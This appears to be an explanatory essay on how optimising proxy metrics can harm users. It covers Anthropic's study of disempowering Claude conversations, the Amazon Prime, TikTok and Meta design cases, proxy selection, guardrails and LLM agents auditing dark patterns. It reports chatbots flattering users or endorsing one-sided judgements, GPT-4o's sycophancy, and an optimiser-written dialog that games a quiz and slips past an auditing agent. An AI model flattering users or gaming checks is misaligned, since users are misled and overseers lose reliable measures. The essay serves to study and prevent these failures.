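Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for harm that ratings might miss. They call an interaction disempowering if it leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Transcripts usually don't show whether this happened, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it. A chatbot creates that potential if, for example, it confirms that a user's partner is "toxic" after hearing one side of an argument, or writes a whole break-up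 message for the user to send.

Another Claude model sorted 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports severely distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severely distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and severely distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

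The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was below average when there were signs that someone had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. But it was still above average when people seemed to have taken on false beliefs and acted on them.

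The way the researchers identified these cases would by itself produce some of this pattern. They identified regretted actions partly by remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from a satisfied person. People may also have liked the advice at first and disliked it once they had seen the results, but the study can't show this because it didn't follow the same people over time.

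The result for false beliefs still matters for choosing proxies, because these users had apparently been misled and were pleased with the conversation. Asking them for another rating a week later might not have helped.

Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?" Writing a message someone requests is a form of directive respect, and many people who delegate a difficult text don't regret it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't always harmful. This makes the high ratings harder to interpret, since some of the conversations the software flagged probably served people well.

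Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make the problem worse. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people like, then use its scores as a reward. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or decision, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the reply that a preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies optimises more strongly for the score, so disempowering replies should have been kept more often if the preference model favoured them. Their share barely changed as the number of replies grew.

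This is better than expected from the raw thumbs ratings, perhaps because Anthropic had trained that preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But the share didn't fall either, so the preference model gave no real protection.

Disempowering potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be newer models, a different mix of users, or people growing more willing to discuss personal problems. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people may also complain less about them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Anthropic suggests safeguards that look for patterns across a user's conversations, and more education for users, but it reports no product changes from the study.

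### Amazon Prime

Regulators can demand internal documents, which can show what a company knew about its design. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages, and Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

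The number of members is a reasonable proxy for how much people value a service, provided they know they are joining and can leave easily. Otherwise, it also includes people who never meant to join or gave up trying to cancel. Comparing the number of clicks needed to join and to leave would have revealed part of the problem without a survey.

Amazon settled in September 2025, shortly after the trial began. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

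The FTC alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected simpler cancellation because it would reduce profits. If so, people knew what the design did and kept it to protect profits. An optimiser given the same goal could arrive at the same six-click cancellation process, and the pages alone wouldn't show whether people had knowingly kept it or software had found it.

### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

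Social media companies tune their products to engagement on a much larger scale. The European Commission has challenged this under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Its first finding on addictive design, published in February 2026, concerned TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode".

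Someone on autopilot produces excellent engagement figures, much as habit raises acceptance on consent banners, but a feed can take up a whole evening.

EUbusiness reports that the Commission based its view on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

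In July the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta's Instagram and Facebook, covering the same four kinds of feature (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

A further finding in November dealt with TikTok's recommendations themselves. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports officials as saying that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The more someone interacts with a type of video on TikTok's "For You" feed, the more of that type the feed recommends. This is harmless for cookery, but a lonely teenager who watches videos about sadness to the end will get more of them, whether they comfort the teenager or make things worse.

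TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but the Commission complains that it didn't analyse them properly or introduce adequate safeguards. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

All of these findings are preliminary, so the companies can still inspect the evidence and respond. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

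Separately, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion in a proposed settlement with US states. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement still needed a court's approval. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, traces the states' investigation to newspaper reports that began in 2021. The states sued in 2023 and the trial opened in August 2026, with the settlement coming about five years after the first reports.

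Meta agreed to a hard cap on how long children can use the platforms each day, an end to push notifications during school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will have extensive access to information and can communicate with the attorneys general. The changes Ortutay lists restrict particular features and the time children spend, but they don't replace engagement with a different measure, so Meta could still optimise for engagement within the new limits.

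The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features to addict children and of hiding the harm. News From The States reports that Meta has not admitted wrongdoing. The settlement ended the trial in its second week, before a jury could decide. Infinite scroll could have come from a plan to keep children hooked, or from many small tests in which the version with more scrolling won. It could also have started with such tests, with managers keeping the results after they learned about the harm.

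Usage figures can't show which of these explanations is correct, though internal messages may show what people knew. Motive matters less in the EU cases because the law requires platforms to assess and reduce their risks. That approach suits automated design because the software has no motives.

### Why some failures become public

Cases like these can't show how often optimisation damages the value it was meant to serve. Companies have little reason to publicise a misleading metric, and those that never check won't discover one. Kohavi and colleagues selected five puzzling results from a programme of thousands of experiments. Published cases also leave out many successes, because a proxy that works well for years doesn't lead to a lawsuit or a public apology.

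Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. GPT-4o's personality changed over a couple of days, and anyone could see the flattery. But a reader of the news site sees one consent dialog for about two seconds and can't know that the site showed someone else a version that made refusing easier.

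## Safeguards in choosing, limiting and checking a proxy

Readers of the news site can't detect this kind of harm, so the team running the optimiser has to look for it. It can do this before the search begins, by choosing the measure and deciding which designs the software may use, then by limiting the search while it runs and testing the winning dialog afterwards.

### Letting users help choose the measure

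The site could invite a panel of readers, including some who usually refuse tracking, and show them pairs of dialogs. Staff would explain what each dialog does and where the data goes, then ask which one treats readers better. The team would keep the candidate measure whose rankings most often match the panel's choices.

Of the four invented dialogs from the theory section, A has plain text and equal buttons, B is a shorter version of A, C puts refusal behind an extra click, and D ticks agreement in advance. Suppose the panel ranks them B, A, C, D from best to worst. Ranking them by agreement speed matches the panel on only one of the six pairs, B over A. Ranking them by comprehension matches on all six, so the team could reject speed before running any trials.

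The explanations matter a lot because a panel that knew only how long each dialog takes might well choose D. Van Schaik and Renaud's participants ranked minimising effort first, perhaps because bad forms had lowered their expectations. A panel can also judge only the dialogs it sees, so its support for comprehension is a poor guide to a trick that none of the four dialogs contains.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

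Companies that have run hundreds of A/B tests can use them to check whether a quick measure tracks a slow one, which they often call the north star metric. Each past test shows how far a change moved each measure. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) used 307 tests of a Google recommendation system to look for quick measures that do this.

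They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured movement in a new test and the true movement of the slow measure:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal).

Here r is the correlation across experiments between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the slow measure. Noise is how much the measured effect varies because users are assigned to groups at random. Signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments.

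The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose the news site wants to predict regret after six months and has two candidates (all figures invented). A comprehension quiz has an r of 0.9, but few readers take it, so its noise is eight times its signal and its quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.30. The time people take to refuse has an r of only 0.6, but its noise is 0.44 times its signal, so its quality is 0.6/√(1 + 0.44) = 0.50. In a small test, the time to refuse is the better proxy. With a hundred times as many readers, the noise almost disappears and the quiz is better, with a quality of 0.87 against 0.60.

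A team can also combine several proxies into a weighted average, using the same mathematics as for choosing a portfolio of shares. Two proxies that nearly always move together shouldn't both get large weights, because the second adds little information.

Estimating r takes care because the same users produce both measures. If one group has unusually keen readers, their clicks and return visits will both be high even if the new design did nothing, and a simple correlation would overstate how well the proxy predicts return visits. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model that separates chance variation from real effects, and the proxies they built performed well against several alternatives.

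The method is partly a defence against the surrogate paradox. In medicine, a surrogate is a quick measure doctors use in place of a slow outcome, such as white blood cell count in place of survival with AIDS. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though the two usually improve together. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. Similarly, moving from dialog B to dialog C improves speed but reduces comprehension.

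Tripuraneni and colleagues argue that, under some further assumptions, choosing the proxy with the highest quality also minimises the chance of such an error. But the method assumes that a new experiment resembles the old ones. They call this assumption strong, though they found no significant evidence against it in their data. It seems reasonable when engineers make small adjustments to a recommendation system, but much less so when a language model writes new dialogs, since a history containing only A and B would make speed look like an excellent proxy. They also built their proxies to judge finished experiments, and software that maximised one directly would search for unusual designs that past experiments don't cover.

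*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments and found that those most likely to show a statistically significant change tended to be the least related to the long-term result. Its method finds the weighted averages of measures for which no other average is both more sensitive and more closely related to the long-term result, and the team then picks one of these. The resulting proxies were eight times as sensitive as the north star metric and consistently moved in the same direction. However, the paper treated the last seven days of an experiment as the long term, so this approach would probably not capture the regret of a reader who wishes, a month later, that they hadn't accepted.

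They also mention a simpler check, which is to make a product worse on purpose and see which measures get worse too. The bug in Bing was an accidental test of this, and searches per person failed it. The news site could run the check at very little cost by showing dialog D to paid volunteers on a dummy site. The volunteers would agree faster, which would rule out agreement speed as a proxy for respect.

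### Removing designs that hide refusal

A team can also exclude the worst designs from the optimiser's options. The site might require a refuse button on the first screen, the same size as the accept button and needing the same number of clicks, and forbid pre-ticked boxes. Software can check each dialog against these rules before any reader sees it. Banning hidden refusal and pre-ticked boxes would by itself leave a bandit 24 of the original 96 dialogs to choose from.

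This is harder when a language model writes the dialogs, because nobody can list the options in advance. The team could instead supply approved parts and let the model arrange them. In *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026), Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues present a catalogue of eight interface patterns that protect privacy. They drew on 102 publications and interviews with 15 practitioners, and released it as a library for the design tool Figma. They then held two workshops and a survey with 11 people to test whether designers find the catalogue useful. The results don't show whether readers understand the resulting pages any better.

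Enforcing a rule in software is more reliable than making a request in a prompt, which did not consistently prevent deceptive designs in Chen and colleagues' tests. But a rule covers only what its writers anticipated. For example, a dialog with two equal buttons could still take three seconds to respond to a refusal, or ask again the next morning. The team should therefore measure the whole process of making a refusal last, including what happens on the next visit.

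### Weighted sums and limits

Suppose the team forgot to remove C and D, and wants a score that includes comprehension as well as speed. It could add the two together:

score = −seconds + w × comprehension in points.

The weight w sets how much comprehension counts.

| Dialog (invented) | Time to agree | Comprehension | Score at w = 0.05 | Score at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 s | 70% | −5.50 | −2.0 |
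| B | 6 s | 74% | −2.30 | 1.4 |
| C | 3 s | 31% | −1.45 | 0.1 |
| D | 1 s | 9% | −0.55 | −0.1 |

D wins at a weight of 0.05 and B wins at 0.1. At 0.05, saving a second improves the overall score if it lowers comprehension by less than 20 points, but at 0.1 the limit is 10. Switching from B to D loses 13 points for each second saved, which is within the first limit but above the second. Few people could say whether saving a second justifies losing 10 points or 20, but that choice determines whether the site ends up with its best dialog or its worst.

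Limits avoid this exchange rate because nobody has to choose a weight. A guardrail metric is a measure that the optimiser doesn't maximise but must keep above a set level, such as 70% comprehension. A hard limit is a condition that every design has to meet, such as equal effort to refuse. If the team applies both and tells the software to find the fastest remaining dialog, it rejects C and D and picks B over A. These limits change which dialogs the search can reach, whereas early stopping could only have ended the search somewhere along the path it takes when optimising for speed.

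The 70% floor is still a judgement, and the optimiser isn't rewarded for exceeding it. A new dialog with 70% comprehension that took five seconds would replace B, which has 74% comprehension and takes six seconds. In the models by Neth and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whatever the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. A guardrail raises that level, but the optimiser will still tend to push comprehension down to it. The team should therefore set the floor at a level it would be content with.

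An average can also hide poor results for one group of readers. If 80% of readers use computers and 20% use phones, comprehension of 80% on computers and 30% on phones averages to 70% overall. Applying the floor to each group separately would catch this, provided enough people in each group take the quiz.

A small quiz can fail a good dialog or pass a bad one by chance. With 50 quiz answers, B would fall below the floor about a quarter of the time. If the team insisted on being 95% confident that a dialog's true comprehension was above 70%, B would need about 800 answers to have a good chance of passing. Under a looser rule that requires only a score of at least 70% on 50 answers, a dialog with a true comprehension of 60% has roughly a 10% chance of passing. If an optimiser tries 20 such dialogs, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 90%. The team can guard against this by testing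 the winning dialog on new readers and judging it only on their answers.

### A dialog that coaches the quiz

Suppose a language model proposes dialog E. The quiz tests whether readers know who will receive their data, and E shows "We share your data with our advertising partners" in large type just above two equal buttons. It puts everything else in small print, including the fact that the partners build a profile of each reader and keep it for years. Readers agree in 4 seconds and 90% answer the quiz correctly, but 27% later withdraw their agreement, compared with 7% for B.

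E passes both limits. It is faster than B and has a higher comprehension score, so it would also beat B in a weighted sum at any positive weight. It comes first at both weights in the table, scoring 0.5 and 5.0. But the quiz no longer measures whether people understand what they are agreeing to. A second quiz with new readers wouldn't help, because E does teach people the answer.

The team needs a held-out measure of the target value, one that the optimiser has no access to. Here it could be the share of readers who withdraw their agreement within a week. With 100 accepting readers for each dialog, the 20-point difference between B and E would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a fairly small check would be enough to reveal the problem with E.

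The measure used for checking has to stay out of the score that the software optimises. If the team rewarded a low reversal rate, the software could achieve it by moving the withdrawal link to a page that nobody visits. Even a measure that the software never receives can become less reliable with repeated use. If each search produces a misleading dialog with a 10% chance of passing the check by luck, and the team restarts the search after each failure, there is about a 65% chance that one will pass within ten attempts. Changing the quiz questions or using a new kind of follow-up would make this less likely.

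Like regret, reversal misses people who never discover a problem. It also misses those who discover one but don't take the trouble to withdraw.

### Following readers for weeks or months

A delayed follow-up deals with some of this. After a week, the site would contact a random sample of readers, show them what they chose and what it allows, and ask whether they would choose it again. Researchers can also ask about people's preferences separately and count how often their choices conflict with those preferences. *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 2022 European Commission study that did this. Among people exposed to deceptive designs, the share of choices that went against stated preferences reached 47% for average consumers and 51% for vulnerable ones.

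Following up with people a week later is difficult for a consent dialog, because the site has to recognise them to contact them, and for those who refused tracking, that might mean tracking them. The site could limit the study to subscribers who have agreed to take part, or pay an outside panel to browse the site for a week, though neither group will be quite like its ordinary readers.

Some harm builds up too slowly for any single follow-up to detect. Suppose the site changes its dialog 20 times in a year and each change lowers comprehension by 1.5 points. Detecting one such change would take more than 13,000 quiz answers for each version, so every test would probably miss the decline while comprehension fell from 74% to 44%. To detect the cumulative drop, the site can keep a random share of readers, perhaps 5%, on the original dialog all year as a long-running control group, then compare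 their comprehension with everyone else's. A 30-point gap would be obvious with 100 answers from each group.

In 2015, Google researchers reported using long experiments to study how people learn to ignore search adverts. They showed two groups different adverts, then gave both groups the same pages. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned. The news site could do the same by showing both groups a neutral dialog at the end of the year. If readers who had spent the year with the optimised dialog accepted the neutral one without looking, they would have learned that habit from the optimised dialog.

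A control group leaves some people with an older dialog that may be worse. Readers who clear their browser data or switch devices will also move between the groups, which makes the difference look smaller than it is.

### Reviewers who can stop a launch

Zito and colleagues describe a common routine at large technology companies, in which a team tests an idea for a week or two and then takes the numbers to a launch review. A review protects users only if somebody there can reject the change even when the numbers are good. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to the good numbers.

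However, people do not reliably detect deceptive design. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people, AI agents that operate websites, and people supervising such agents on 16 types of deceptive design. People fell for the designs through habit and mental shortcuts. The agents often failed to notice the manipulation, and sometimes carried on with the task even when they did. Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the designs, but it was tiring and narrowed people's attention, so some still got through.

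A reviewer who approves 50 dialogs in an afternoon will probably develop habits of this kind. It would help to give reviewers a specific task instead of a general request to look for problems. They could try to refuse tracking on a small phone, with only a keyboard, or with a screen reader, and record how long it takes. They should also see the version that each audience gets, because a personalised system can treat most readers well while misleading a small group. The person with the veto shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the acceptance rate.

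### Audits by language-model agents

Since people can't read everything a language model writes, a team might ask another model to check it. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested this kind of checking in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, using 456 websites run by data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Californian law lets people ask these companies for a copy of their data. On each site, an agent built on GPT-5 looked for how to make such a request and filled in forms without submitting them. It then reported whether it had encountered any of eight kinds of deceptive design and gave its evidence.

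The researchers first examined 100 of the sites by hand. Two people labelled the same 20 sites, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement rose to 0.74 on another 20 sites. The low initial score suggests that human reviewers need a written standard too.

The instructions made a big difference to the agent's accuracy.

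| Instructions to the agent | Correct labels | Deceptive designs found | Reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 70.8% | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| Definitions and the role of an auditor | 63.6% | 73.3% | 49.9% |
| The same, with worked examples | 83.5% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 86.7% | 74.4% | 88.0% |

Telling the agent that it was an auditor helped it find more deceptive designs but did not make it better at distinguishing them from acceptable ones, and half of its reports were false alarms. Worked examples corrected most of this. The published error rates imply that an agent that always answered "no" would have been right about 63% of the time, so the 86.7% accuracy is good but less impressive than it sounds. Some of the examples also came from the 100 test sites, which may have inflated the result.

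The agent was best at finding tricks visible on a single page. It found 91% of the cases with unnecessary steps and every case in which a distraction competed with the option people needed, but only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information. People had found hidden information on about 45% of the sites, judging by the error rates, but the agent reported it on 21%. Sun and colleagues explain that it often didn't open sections that expand when clicked, and missed links that didn't look like links. It also seemed to lose track of instructions it had read several pages earlier, and had trouble deciding when a demand for identity documents was excessive.

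The agent completed the process on 81% of the sites. On the rest, the browser software failed, a security check blocked the agent, or the agent couldn't find or finish the form. The researchers left these sites out of the accuracy figures. That was cautious, but it means the figures omit any site that hides its form well enough to defeat the agent, much as a measure of agreement speed omits readers who give up.

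At about $0.52 a site, the whole audit would cost less than $250, so a regulator or a small charity could afford this kind of check. Sun and colleagues recommend using agents to flag suspicious sites for people to examine. That seems right for websites designed without the agent in mind.

An optimiser makes the agent's errors more serious, because it can select a single misleading design that gets through. If a language model writes ten dialogs that hide information, and the agent has a 40.5% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten is about one in 8,400. Even an agent that caught 90% would stop all ten only about a third of the time. If the misleading dialogs also get the fastest agreement, the bandit will choose one that the agent missed. Like the judge that filtered a chatbot's training data, an agent that screens every draft becomes part of the proxy. The news site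 should use a simple program to count clicks, keep the agent for a first look at the text, and have people examine the winning dialog.

### The legal floor

Some designs are unlawful however well they score. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given and informed. Its preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes, so dialog D would not obtain valid consent. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, which makes reversal a better measure.

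Dialog C is nearly as clear. In January 2023, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, published a report on cookie banners. The vast majority of the authorities considered it an infringement to show a button for accepting cookies on a screen with no way to refuse them. A few disagreed because the EU's separate law on cookies doesn't explicitly mention a refuse button. The taskforce set no general standard for colour and contrast, leaving them to be judged case by case.

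Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise distort their ability to decide freely. The act's preamble gives examples such as asking people again after they have chosen, and making it harder to cancel than to sign up. But Rijo points out that the article doesn't apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or by EU consumer law. It also applies only to platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it would do little about a consent dialog on a newspaper's own site.

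The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would fill much of this gap. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would stop any trader from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Because that wording concerns a design's likely effect, a company probably couldn't excuse a misleading dialog by saying that software chose it. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which is a short time, according to the blog, for a change that affects so many websites.

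The proposal also includes a list of designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports ten, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. A fixed list has the same weakness as the site's own rules, since an optimiser can find a trick that isn't on it. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, and the general ban would cover designs not on the list.

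Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome the power to update the list but would extend it to offline practices (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). They also describe a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the act's new digital rules. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users (*The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026).

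Legal rules like these would remove C and D from the design space in most of Europe. Dialog E is harder for a regulator to catch because its buttons are equal, its large print is true, and the small print contains the rest of the information. A regulator could argue that readers did not give properly informed consent, but it would need evidence such as the reversal rate, which only the site has.

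### What the safeguards cost

Companies can fairly object that all this takes time and money. Readers also lose time, because B takes five seconds longer than D, which adds up to more than four minutes a week for someone who visits 53 sites in that time. A browser-level choice would save much more time than a ticked box and still leave the decision to the reader, but a single news site can't introduce one.

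The experiment by Farronato and colleagues suggests that a site would lose roughly 8% to 11% of its consents if it put a hidden refuse button back on the first screen. This would be a real loss for a newspaper that relies on advertising, although the lost revenue would depend on how much more advertisers pay for readers they can track.

Most of those lost consents would come from people who didn't want to consent, and a company may not be able to rely on such consents anyway. Rijo notes that under Californian law, agreement obtained through a deceptive interface doesn't count as consent, and that a US federal order in 2026 voided consent obtained this way. Companies can also end up paying heavily, as Amazon did in its $2.5 billion settlement.

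Still, most companies never receive such a bill. The Commission's 2022 study found at least one deceptive design on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. An honest site may lose money to less honest rivals, and it can't count on readers to notice and reward it. This is a good argument for legal rules that bind every site. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The Commission is also the Act's proposer, and the estimated benefit is to consumers rather than to the companies that would have to change.

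The long-term effect on revenue can also be better than a short test suggests. After the study of search adverts, Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages, and the researchers argued that satisfying users made business sense. This may not apply to the consent dialog, because search users see the same page many times a day and learn from it, while a news reader may see the dialog only once.

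The delay is easier to manage. An optimiser can keep using a fast measure within the limits, and only the few dialogs that the team might launch have to wait a week for the held-out measure. Checking how many clicks it takes to refuse requires no traffic. A small site that can manage only one safeguard should probably start with this check, because hiding the refuse button is the trick with the best evidence of harm and the easiest to rule out.
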